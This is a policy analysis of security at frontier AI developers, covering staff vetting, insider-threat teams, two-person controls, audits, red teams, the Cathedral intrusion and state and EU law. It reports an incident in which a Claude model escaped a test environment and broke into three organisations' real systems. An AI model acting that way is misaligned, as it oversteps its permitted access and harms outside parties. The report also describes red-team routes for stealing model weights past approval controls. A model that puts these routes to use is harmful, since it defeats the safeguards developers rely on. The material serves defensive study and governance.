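Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, and review the assignments each year. The level depends on how much access the job gives to covered models and the systems that protect them. SenL-1 is for ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the model weights. These levels are unrelated to RAND's scale of attackers.

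| Staff level | Vetting | Obligations added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A detailed disclosure form | Keep information confidential and acknowledge monitoring |
| SenL-3 | The same form | Report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Give notice of travel and accept that some actions need two people |
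| SenL-5 | The form and interviews | Follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

The vetting form is modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire for American security clearances, but the developer can check the answers only against sources that a private company may lawfully use. Staff monitoring ranges from occasional criminal checks and account audits at the lowest levels to close observation of what SenL-5 staff do on the most sensitive systems.

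Developers would rescreen staff every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, and also whenever someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring turns up a concern. If a problem such as a sudden debt is equally likely to begin at any time, the average wait for the next routine check is nine months at SenL-1 and six and a half months at SenL-5. The average is two and a half years on a nuclear plant's five-year cycle and three and a half years on an electricity company's seven-year cycle. Even six months is plenty of time for a theft, so the draft relies heavily on monitoring between checks.

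Vetting will also miss some people. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the insider threat, because foreign agents are hard to catch. The SL5 draft therefore limits what a trusted person can do alone. Two authorised people must always be present in a red zone, and two must approve any copying of the weights.

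The two-person rule helps less as the number of custodians grows. Suppose each custodian has a 1 per cent chance of being willing to steal. Among 30 custodians, the chance that at least one is willing is 26 per cent, and the chance that at least two are is about 4 per cent. Among 100 custodians, the chance that at least two are willing rises to 26 per cent. A developer that goes from 30 custodians to 100 could therefore lose the whole benefit of the rule, if willing thieves can find each other and work together. Rotating the pairs, as NIST advises, helps less if a foreign intelligence service has recruited several custodians and can coordinate them.

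The draft makes it difficult to keep the number of SenL-5 staff small. Only they may enter a red zone without an escort, and every access point to the protected network is in a red zone. A SenL-4 researcher would therefore need a SenL-5 colleague watching all day. If one escort could watch five researchers, a team of 200 would need 40 escorts at a time. The developer could promote the researchers to SenL-5 instead, but then far more people could move around the red zones without an escort.

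Restrictions on former staff have limits too. Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, which generally does not enforce noncompete agreements. A developer can still forbid former staff to reveal its secrets, but it may struggle to prove that they have. As RAND points out, algorithmic insights exist in people's expertise as well as in code and documents, so a departing researcher takes some of them without copying anything.

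### What an insider-threat team does

The SL5 draft calls for an insider-threat programme that brings together information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security. It builds on NIST guidance that recommends combining technical and non-technical information. According to that guidance, some kinds of insider crime often follow visible trouble at work, such as lasting resentment or conflicts with colleagues. Computer logs may not show these problems, and a manager who knows about them has no reason to look at the logs.

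An invented case illustrates how the team might work. Information security notices that an engineer's account has opened 60 internal documents over two weeks, mostly late at night. Someone has also printed many of them from a shared account. The files are too small to trigger an alarm for large transfers, and the engineer may be catching up on work.

Human resources knows that the engineer lost a promotion in the spring and has since argued with a manager. It also approved late hours for the engineer after the birth of a child, which makes the timing less suspicious. Physical security checks the door records and finds that nobody else was in the office during the printing. Personnel security discovers that the engineer has an undeclared consulting job with a start-up abroad.

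The case against the engineer now looks strong, but only the legal department knows that the engineer complained a month earlier that the company had misreported a safety test. Some of the documents concern that test, and punishing an employee for gathering evidence could be unlawful retaliation. The lawyers keep the manager named in the complaint out of the case and limit the search to company accounts.

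The team asks a machine-learning researcher to read the documents. Twenty of them concern the safety test. The other 40 look unrelated to each other, but together they contain almost everything a competitor would need to reproduce a new training method. The complaint does not account for these 40 documents. The team suspends the engineer's access to training documents and weights, keeps the engineer on full pay, and asks for an explanation. Someone outside the team investigates the safety complaint.

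Combining the departments' information also reduces false alarms. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and its software wrongly flags 2 per cent of the innocent ones, or about 40 people. If 5 per cent of innocent staff have an unrelated warning sign, such as an undeclared second job, requiring both signs reduces the 40 to about two. The company would then miss a thief who shows only one sign, so it might instead use the second sign to decide which cases to examine first.

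The team's members need vetting too, because a spy on the team would learn which employees have debts or grievances. The nuclear rule requires operators to check the people who handle vetting files.

Outsiders usually learn little about how well such a team works. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave Anthropic credit for insider-threat detection because its policy indicated that it had a programme. A programme that barely functioned could have earned the same mark. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers describe their checks for high-risk jobs and report cases in which staff broke security rules, whether or not they meant harm. This would give outsiders better evidence of whether the programme works.

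### Machine-learning expertise

The researcher in the invented case could tell which documents were valuable. Security staff need researchers' help with more routine decisions too, such as whether an unusual request to read a model's weights is part of a normal experiment. If they cannot tell, they may approve every request or delay ordinary research until other staff look for ways around them. They also need this help to monitor AI agents, which the SL5 draft treats as possible insiders.

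A red team can miss important targets for the same reason. A team of conventional hackers might attack the main store of weights, fail to get in, and report that the defences held. A machine-learning engineer would know that training software regularly saves full copies of the model, and that researchers who study a model's inner workings need tools that read its weights directly. The engineer could also test whether anyone notices a small change to the training data. Hackers would still be better at breaking into the network, so the red team needs both kinds of expert.

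Gekker and colleagues note that few people have expertise in both machine learning and cybersecurity. Developers can work around the shortage by pairing specialists from each field. The SL5 draft combined expertise on a larger scale, with about 100 technical contributors, including AI researchers, security staff from AI companies, hardware engineers and government specialists.

### Who can stop a training run or a release?

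Under the SL5 draft, the insider-threat programme can suspend a person's access if there are signs of risk. Suspension comes too late if the person has already tampered with a training run, or if a model about to be released may contain a backdoor. Someone then has to stop the run or hold back the model, which can be very expensive.

A head of security who reports to the executive in charge of a release can delay it only with the permission of the person who has the most to lose from the delay. One solution would be to let the head of security pause a release for a few days without permission. The chief executive could overrule the pause, but would have to explain the decision to the board in writing. The time limit would keep the security team from blocking a release indefinitely over a weak suspicion.

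METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes sections on assigning responsibility for serious risks, allocating resources and protecting staff from retaliation. Written responsibilities are most useful when they leave little room for pressure to influence decisions. At a nuclear plant, for example, the official who decides on access may not grant it until all the required information has arrived, even if a manager is short of staff.

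### What a private employer can ask

A standard commercial background check covers little more than criminal records and past jobs. Gekker and colleagues contrast this with government investigations, which can cover finances, foreign contacts, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. Lying to a government investigator can also have legal consequences beyond losing the job.

The government can also search records that companies cannot. According to *The Personnel Vetting Process* by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, the government now checks cleared staff continuously in seven categories, including terrorism, foreign travel and suspicious financial activity. Some agencies also require a polygraph test. A government agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor anyone seeking a clearance, and that person must need classified information for their work.

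State law also limits vetting. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a California law under which an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, obtain written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should not show a counterintelligence assessment to the person it assesses. Thiergart and colleagues include monitoring in California and Illinois, and screening non-citizens and overseas staff, in their list of unsolved problems.

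Most of the checks in the nuclear rule are compatible with openness, because private operators carry them out with the applicant's consent and let applicants correct the record. Operators can ask intrusive questions because the federal rule requires them to. A similar rule could let AI developers ask most of the same questions. It would not solve Lyons's problem, which is that disclosing some intelligence to an applicant would warn a spy that someone was watching.

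### Foreign researchers

Strict vetting could also drive away people developers need. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Another study found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at major AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. China is trying to recruit such researchers, so an American company that treats them all as suspects may help its main foreign rivals.

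Export law makes the problem more urgent. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off access for its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

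Just Security argues for judging people by their ties and conduct. Existing rules for defence technology allow certain transfers to foreign employees if the employer screens those employees for "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business there. Most AI staff would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists. People who test unreleased models for weapons or hacking abilities would be screened for substantive contacts, and the few who could move raw weights would face something close to a clearance investigation.

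This would spare most foreign staff from intrusive questions, but some would still lose access because of their nationality. The government's policy is to refuse licences to share military technical data with Chinese nationals, so a developer might have to exclude them from tests that could produce weapons information, even if their personal records are clean.

### Privacy and whistleblowing

Monitoring can harm honest employees. If a company asks about mental health treatment, some staff may avoid getting help. If it records every message and door entry, it can find out who has spoken to a journalist or a regulator. The engineer in the invented case had a real complaint, and a less careful team might have used the undeclared job as an excuse to get rid of a critic. Staff who expect such retaliation will keep quiet about safety problems, including security failures that the company needs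 to know about.

Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict rules can slow research and make an employer less attractive. Developers can limit both effects by reserving the most intrusive checks for the few jobs that need them. The SL5 draft does this only in part. Even SenL-1 staff would fill in a form modelled on a clearance questionnaire, and a cafeteria manager with no access to models would have good reason to object to that.

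A developer could also adopt the nuclear industry's right of review, and let staff report safety concerns through a channel that the insider-threat team cannot read. A spy could use this channel to send out secrets, but the company could reduce the risk by limiting the size of attachments and having a small group outside management receive the reports.

### Government-supported checks

Government help could fill some of the gaps in private vetting. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to develop voluntary partnerships with AI companies. These may include vetting staff, sharing threat intelligence and running joint red-team exercises.

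Gekker and colleagues describe two ways the government could help vet staff. It could extend security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, or run selected checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. The second approach would suit AI developers better, because American clearances are generally open only to citizens. The experts they consulted ranked government-supported checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not place them in the top ten for importance.

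The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* also sets out two paths. A formal partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance, but it might need a new law. Developers could adopt the five staff levels without waiting for one, though they would still benefit from government information. Watchlist checks in the old chemical security programme cost about a dollar per person, so the simplest government help could be cheap. Investigations with interviews would cost much more, which is another reason to have few custodians.

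Just Security suggests that, to avoid the problem Lyons raised, the government keep the sensitive intelligence and send the developer only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override the relevant state procedures for a small set of sensitive AI jobs while leaving workers' other protections in place.

A secret recommendation based on a mistake, such as confusing two people with the same name, could end someone's career at a frontier developer, and the employee could not correct an error they didn't know about. Walsh and colleagues note that people who fail government vetting may have a right to appeal, depending on the agency. Congress could guarantee AI staff a similar right and let an independent reviewer with a security clearance read the file on the employee's behalf.

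## How could outsiders check that an AI developer is secure?

Customers and officials cannot see inside an AI developer's network to confirm any claim that it vets its staff and guards its model weights. They have reason to want proof, since auditors found basic weaknesses at defence contractors that had vouched for their own security. Several kinds of outside check exist, and some provide much more evidence than others.

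### Certificates, inspections and attacks

Companies often show customers a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security. To qualify, a company must list its risks, choose controls for them and keep both under review. A private auditor confirms that this process works and returns each year during the certificate's three-year term.

In a SOC 2 report, which is common in the United States, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

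The developer pays for either check and decides which systems it covers. A developer could therefore hold a valid certificate that covers the chatbot it sells to businesses but not the research network where engineers handle the weights.

A regulator's inspectors can go wherever the law allows, even without the company's consent. Gekker and colleagues suggest the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors as a model for AI. At least two work full-time at every operating reactor, so they see how staff behave on ordinary days as well as during an audit.

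Penetration testers are hired hackers who look for flaws in an agreed set of systems. A red team usually has a goal, such as copying a model's weights, and may pursue it by combining a software flaw, a deceptive phone call and an unlocked door.

| Check | Who does it | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | A private auditor | How the company manages security risks | Systems outside the chosen scope |
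| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | The controls the company describes | Risks the company has not described |
| Regulatory inspection | Government inspectors | Compliance with a law or licence | Dangers the rules did not foresee |
| Penetration test | Hired hackers | Flaws in listed systems | Routes through other systems |
| Red-team exercise | Hired or assigned attackers | Whether an attacker can reach a goal | Methods beyond the team's ability |

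### One control, three tests

These checks can differ greatly. For example, the SL5 draft requires two people to approve any copy of a covered model's weights. A developer that has adopted this rule might ask an auditor to test it.

The auditor first examines the design, starting with what counts as a copy of the weights. Training software regularly saves the whole model, and servers load the weights whenever they start. Work would stop if two people had to approve each of these copies, so the developer exempts automatic jobs. The auditor then asks who can change where an automatic job sends its files, because an engineer who can do so alone can copy the weights without anyone else's approval. The auditor also checks whether one person could control two accounts and who can use the emergency override.

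Another question is whether an AI agent may act as one of the two approvers. Gekker and colleagues warn against relying on one agent to review another, because agents trained on similar data tend to miss the same problems and fall for the same tricks. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of bad requests, both will miss only 1 per cent if their mistakes are independent, but 10 per cent if they always make the same mistakes.

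The auditor next examines a year of records to see whether staff follow the design. The log lists 1,200 copies made by hand. The auditor picks 60 at random and checks that each has two approvals, from different people, dated before the copy. If 2 per cent of all the copies lacked a second approval, the sample has about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If a thief made a single unapproved copy, the chance of finding it is only 5 per cent. Software can instead check all 1,200 entries and flag approvals given within two seconds of the request, which suggest that the approver did not read it.

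The approval log may also be incomplete, so the auditor compares it with the storage system's own record of large transfers. That record shows 1,212 copies, 12 more than the log. Those 12 copies bypassed the approval system, and the auditor could not have found them by sampling the log.

Finally, a red team tries to steal the weights, starting with one engineer's stolen password. It waits for a real outage at three in the morning, requests an urgent copy to a "backup" server that it controls, and gets a tired colleague to approve the request. The theft appears in the log as a copy with two valid approvals, so an auditor reviewing the year's records would count it as evidence that the control worked.

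The developer could respond by making the approval screen show where the copy is going and blocking any destination not on an approved list. The red team should then try again, because a fix that stops one trick may not stop a similar one. Even if the second attack fails, the auditor still needs the records, since a few days of attacks reveal little about what staff did during the rest of the year.

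### How strong can a red team be?

If a red team steals a developer's model weights, it proves that theft is possible, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the weights are secure. That evidence is stronger when the team is more skilled. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer's defences contain a flaw that a leading state could use. If a red team that would find such a flaw 60 per cent of the time finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to 29 per cent. If the team would find it only 10 per cent of the time, it falls to just 47 per cent.

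Gekker and colleagues report that developers can generally buy tests that imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, though the tests are often expensive. No commercial service can fully simulate an OC5 attacker, which is unsurprising given the staff and money that RAND assigns to that class.

They propose giving the red team some of what such an attacker would obtain, so that it can spend its time on the remaining defences. The team might receive an employee's login, entry to the building, details of the internal systems, and the network access that a previously unknown software flaw would provide. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it tests only the methods that its designers thought of, which cannot include techniques that only a foreign intelligence service knows.

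Commercial exercises often fall short for simpler reasons. The client gives the team too little money, forbids the most effective attacks or does not fix what the team finds. Gekker and colleagues want written specifications to prevent this. For each class of attacker, a specification would set the team's size and expertise, and the exercise's length and budget. It would also cover whether the team may use malware, deceive staff, imitate a spy's approach to an employee or test the locks. Some exercises would be run without telling the security staff, to see whether they notice.

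The specifications would also cover what happens after a test. In the paper's example, the developer has two weeks to fix an urgent flaw and four weeks to fix a high-priority one, followed by a new test. The developer would also have to decide what to do about weaknesses that the team noticed but could not exploit in the time available, since an attacker with more time might succeed. Repeated findings of the same kind could require a change to the whole system rather than another patch. Financial rewards for thorough work would discourage a team from stopping after it finds one easy flaw.

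A government red team can draw on intelligence about what foreign services are doing, so Gekker and colleagues think it could assess a developer's security better than a private firm could. They also recommend "purple-teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together and the defenders learn from each attack as it happens. That should lead to faster improvements, but it cannot show whether the defenders would have caught the attack without help.

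Testing carries risks, especially when AI agents carry out the attacks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and broke into the real systems of three organisations. A red team that uses agents needs firm technical limits on which systems the agents can reach.

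### Cathedral and the rules for uninvited tests

Many companies also learn about weaknesses through vulnerability disclosure programmes, which permit outside researchers to test certain systems under published rules. Some programmes, known as bug bounties, pay researchers for what they find.

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up a few months old, announced that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through software Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, human resources and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models.

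Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said these did not include model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It also said Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

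If Anthropic's account is right, the attack did not get near the weights. It may still have come close to valuable secrets, because an algorithmic insight can fit in a short message or a meeting transcript. Cathedral's entry is therefore better evidence of how well methods and staff information were protected than of how well the weights were. A red team told to attack only the systems that hold the weights would not have tried this route.

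The two companies also disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. The fullest account, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), draws on the Washington Post's reporting. Anthropic accused Cathedral of not fully following the bounty programme's rules, not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems, and exaggerating the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem that is common among companies that connect outside software to their systems, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

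Neither side is neutral, since Anthropic has a reputation to protect and Cathedral sells security tools. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies have hired it. Cathedral's report was still a draft, and nobody had named the software or the flaws, so outsiders could not settle the disagreement themselves.

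Clearer rules could have narrowed the dispute. A programme can state how far researchers may go after getting in, when they must stop and report, and what records they must hand over. If they have to stop as soon as they get in, they cannot show what an attacker could reach, and the company may dismiss the flaw as minor. But if they may keep going, they will read private information about employees who never agreed to the test. As a compromise, researchers could stop, report the entry, and continue only with someone from the company watching.

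Suppliers' software complicates this further, because a developer may not have the right to let outsiders attack another company's product. The developer could negotiate that right when it buys the software. Without that right, honest researchers may avoid the route that Cathedral took, but spies can still use it.

### Audits of the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes replacing this patchwork with regular audits. Independent experts with access to confidential information would check what developers claim about safety and security, and compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Some contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have first-hand experience of the work but may also gain from demand for it.

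The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse of a model, unintended behaviour by a model, failures of information security such as stolen weights, and wider social harms such as addiction. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, decision-making and the models it uses only internally. This breadth is useful for security because a thief may reach the weights through a supplier or a careless manager. But a company could present a good overall result after very little security testing, unless the audit report gives a separate conclusion for each kind of risk.

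Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how confident an auditor can be in an audit's conclusions. These are separate from RAND's security levels. A very reliable audit could find that a developer's defences are weak.

| Assurance level | What it involves | Status or recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavy reliance on information from the company, often about one system | The best existing practice, and a starting point for all frontier AI |
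| AAL-2 | More confidential information and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

To check the two-person rule, an auditor near the bottom of this scale might read the policy and the log that the developer provides. Further up, the auditor would choose which records to examine, interview the approvers and compare the log with the storage system's records. At the top, the auditor would have to be sure that the developer had not forged both sets of records, which would probably require tamper-resistant evidence from the hardware.

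Hardware could eventually do some of this checking. Gekker and colleagues describe chips that can produce a cryptographic proof of which software they are running, so an outsider can verify the software without reading the weights. But different manufacturers' chips do not yet share a format for these proofs. Researchers may also be able to prove mathematically that a network cannot send out more than a set amount of data. An auditor could then verify the limit directly, although the proof would be only as reliable as its description of the network.

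#### Access without leaks

Auditors need a great deal of access. Brundage and colleagues list model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance documents and interviews with staff. Each of these could help a rival or a spy. An audit firm that visited all the leading developers would also be a very attractive target, since a spy who recruited one of its employees might learn every developer's weaknesses.

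The paper proposes letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could summarise or analyse documents too sensitive for the auditors to read. The public would get a summary or redacted report, while the board, executives and in some cases regulators would get the full version. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers on similar terms.

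Gekker and colleagues agree that auditors should protect secrets, and suggest using people with security clearances. They also say that a company's wish for confidentiality should not limit what the auditors examine, especially where the risks are high. Otherwise, a developer could call its weakest system too sensitive to inspect.

#### Independence and speed

Whoever pays an auditor can influence the result without asking for anything improper, because an auditor who depends on a few large clients has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit jobs and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for the most lenient firm. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

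These rules would be hard to apply at first because few people understand both AI and security. Many of the best candidates will have worked for a frontier developer recently or hope to do so soon. A long waiting period would protect independence but could leave auditors who cannot recognise weaknesses. The paper suggests that small audit organisations pool their expertise.

Someone would also need to check the auditors. The model for this oversight is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after auditors failed to stop the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. A similar non-profit for AI would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

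An annual audit may be too slow for companies that change their systems every week. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. A finding about the two-person rule might lapse if the developer moved its model weights to a new data centre. Auditors would return after major events such as a new model or a serious incident, and software would monitor settings that change often.

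### How experts ranked audits and red teams

Gekker and colleagues provide some evidence of how specialists weigh these measures. They interviewed senior experts to collect ideas, then asked 14 people from industry, government and civil society to refine and score the best ones at a workshop. Seven more experts judged how hard each idea would be to carry out. Protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance and red-team specifications ranked second for cost-effectiveness, but neither made the top ten for both.

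The two lists differ because the cost-effectiveness score combines importance with how much others are already doing and the effort required, including both money and coordination. A small group could write a red-team specification fairly quickly, whereas an audit system needs standards, trained auditors and the cooperation of rival companies. The high cost-effectiveness rank of red-team specifications therefore doesn't mean that they matter more than audits.

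The ranking comes from a small group, and some people involved had a financial interest in the answers. Gekker and two colleagues work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI developers and governments. Those two colleagues also own part of the company. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. RAND had the paper reviewed by people with no financial stake, who knew about the conflicts of interest and looked for signs that these had affected the method or the recommendations.

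This review reduces the concern but does not remove it, because the choice of questions and participants could have favoured red-teaming before scoring began. The claim that commercial teams cannot imitate OC5 attackers is easier to trust because it goes against Irregular's interest in selling red-team tests, although it also supports the case for buying better ones.

Gekker and colleagues also admit that nobody has shown how well AI security audits work. They call for studies of whether audits find real weaknesses, whether different auditors reach the same conclusion about a company, and whether companies that do well in audits suffer fewer incidents. Researchers could study the second question soon by sending two audit teams to one developer. The third would take much longer to study, because serious breaches at any one company are rare.

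### What outside reviewers have reported so far

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done the most detailed outside reviews of a frontier developer, examining several of Anthropic's risk reports. The reviews cover what the models might do and how fast AI is speeding up research, but none audited how well Anthropic protects its weights. They still show what access an outsider can get and what the outsider can then publish.

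The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR got more evidence in writing and in conversation.

METR has since disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that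 those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

#### What redaction does to a review

METR published that review in November alongside a larger study of research speed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic from mid-August to late October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

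Anthropic could remove any confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

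Readers therefore know that the redactions matter, but they cannot repeat METR's reasoning. This is a particular problem because much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. Another expert might have reached a different estimate from the same material.

Redaction does not always have this effect. After METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, a reader asked about the missing passages. METR's Sato listed them, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none had affected the conclusions. Two reports with the same amount of text removed can differ greatly in how much a reader can check, and only the reviewer can say whether the missing text affected the conclusions.

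A security audit would probably need even heavier redaction than METR's study of research speed, because describing an unfixed flaw could help a thief exploit it. Heavier redaction would also give the developer more opportunity to hide an embarrassing failure behind a legitimate reason for secrecy. A second auditor could read the full evidence and state publicly whether it supports the first auditor's conclusion. The developer could also agree in advance to release certain results once it has fixed a flaw, since customers could then learn a good deal from them with little benefit to a thief. For instance, it might disclose that a red team with one engineer's password copied a test file the size of the weights in nine days, and that a second team failed after the repair.

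## What does the law require, and what stricter regimes are proposed?

Developers can refuse most of these audits and tests because few laws require them. As of December 2026, the European Union requires the largest developers to protect their models. California requires them to publish how they protect their models and to follow what they publish, and New York will do the same in January 2027. The United States has no federal law specifically on the security of frontier AI, but members of Congress have proposed three bills that would create a regulator.

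### The European Union's duty to protect

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches in August 2026.

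The word "adequate" is vague, so the EU also has a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the legal duty and show how it does so. Under the code, each developer sets a security goal that names the attackers it means to withstand. These must include outside attackers not working for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The developer then adopts safeguards to match, such as encrypting unreleased weights, listing every device that holds them, and checking the backgrounds of people who could reach them. It may substitute others that achieve the same result.

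This is mostly a performance-based standard, and the developer has much influence over how demanding it is. A company could plan only for attacks by criminal gangs and disgruntled staff, and argue that it does not expect attacks from a leading state's best spies. The Commission's AI Office could dispute that, since it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts. But the act does not set up regular inspections of data centres, so the office may not learn about a weak security goal or a missing safeguard until something goes wrong.

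The code also exempts models less capable than a model that anyone can already download. Protecting their weights would cost money but achieve little, since a thief could simply download the more capable model.

### California's and New York's duties to disclose

American state bills have put more weight on transparency and less on liability since California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding safety bill, in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributes this shift partly to the controversy over SB 1047.

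California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer can comply more easily with a modest plan than with an ambitious one it struggles to carry out. This gives developers a reason to keep their published commitments vague.

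New York's RAISE Act, as amended before taking effect, largely follows California's law. It adds an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and requires them to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

| | EU AI Act and code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models above 10²⁵ FLOPs, and others the Commission names | Mainly developers above 10²⁶ FLOPs and $500 million in revenue | Much the same developers as in California |
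| What they must protect | The model and its physical infrastructure | Unreleased weights, as their own framework describes | Unreleased weights, as their own framework describes |
| Type of duty | To act | To disclose, and to keep to what they disclose | To disclose, and to keep to what they disclose |
| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | The state's attorney general, who can sue | A new state office and the attorney general |
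| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The laws also differ on whether a developer has to report a theft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the two states' definitions of a "critical safety incident" generally require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or lost property. If a foreign spy copied the weights of a developer that follows the European code, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within five days of learning about the theft, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Under the state laws, the theft alone would not count as a critical safety incident, although a warning would help other developers most in the early weeks.

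CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, warns that seemingly small disagreements over definitions and scope have blocked legislation before. How to treat stolen weights is one such detail, and a federal law that copied the states' definition would have the same gap. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

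The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would risk a fine of up to $300 million under European law, but $1 million for a single violation in California. The American laws therefore depend mostly on embarrassment, and on customers and journalists reading the frameworks closely enough to notice when a company breaks its commitments.

### The executive order of June 2026

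The Trump administration at first paid little attention to AI's national security risks and focused on trying to override state safety laws. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in the administration's approach to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and its hacking abilities. At the start of June, the White House issued an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules the next day (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

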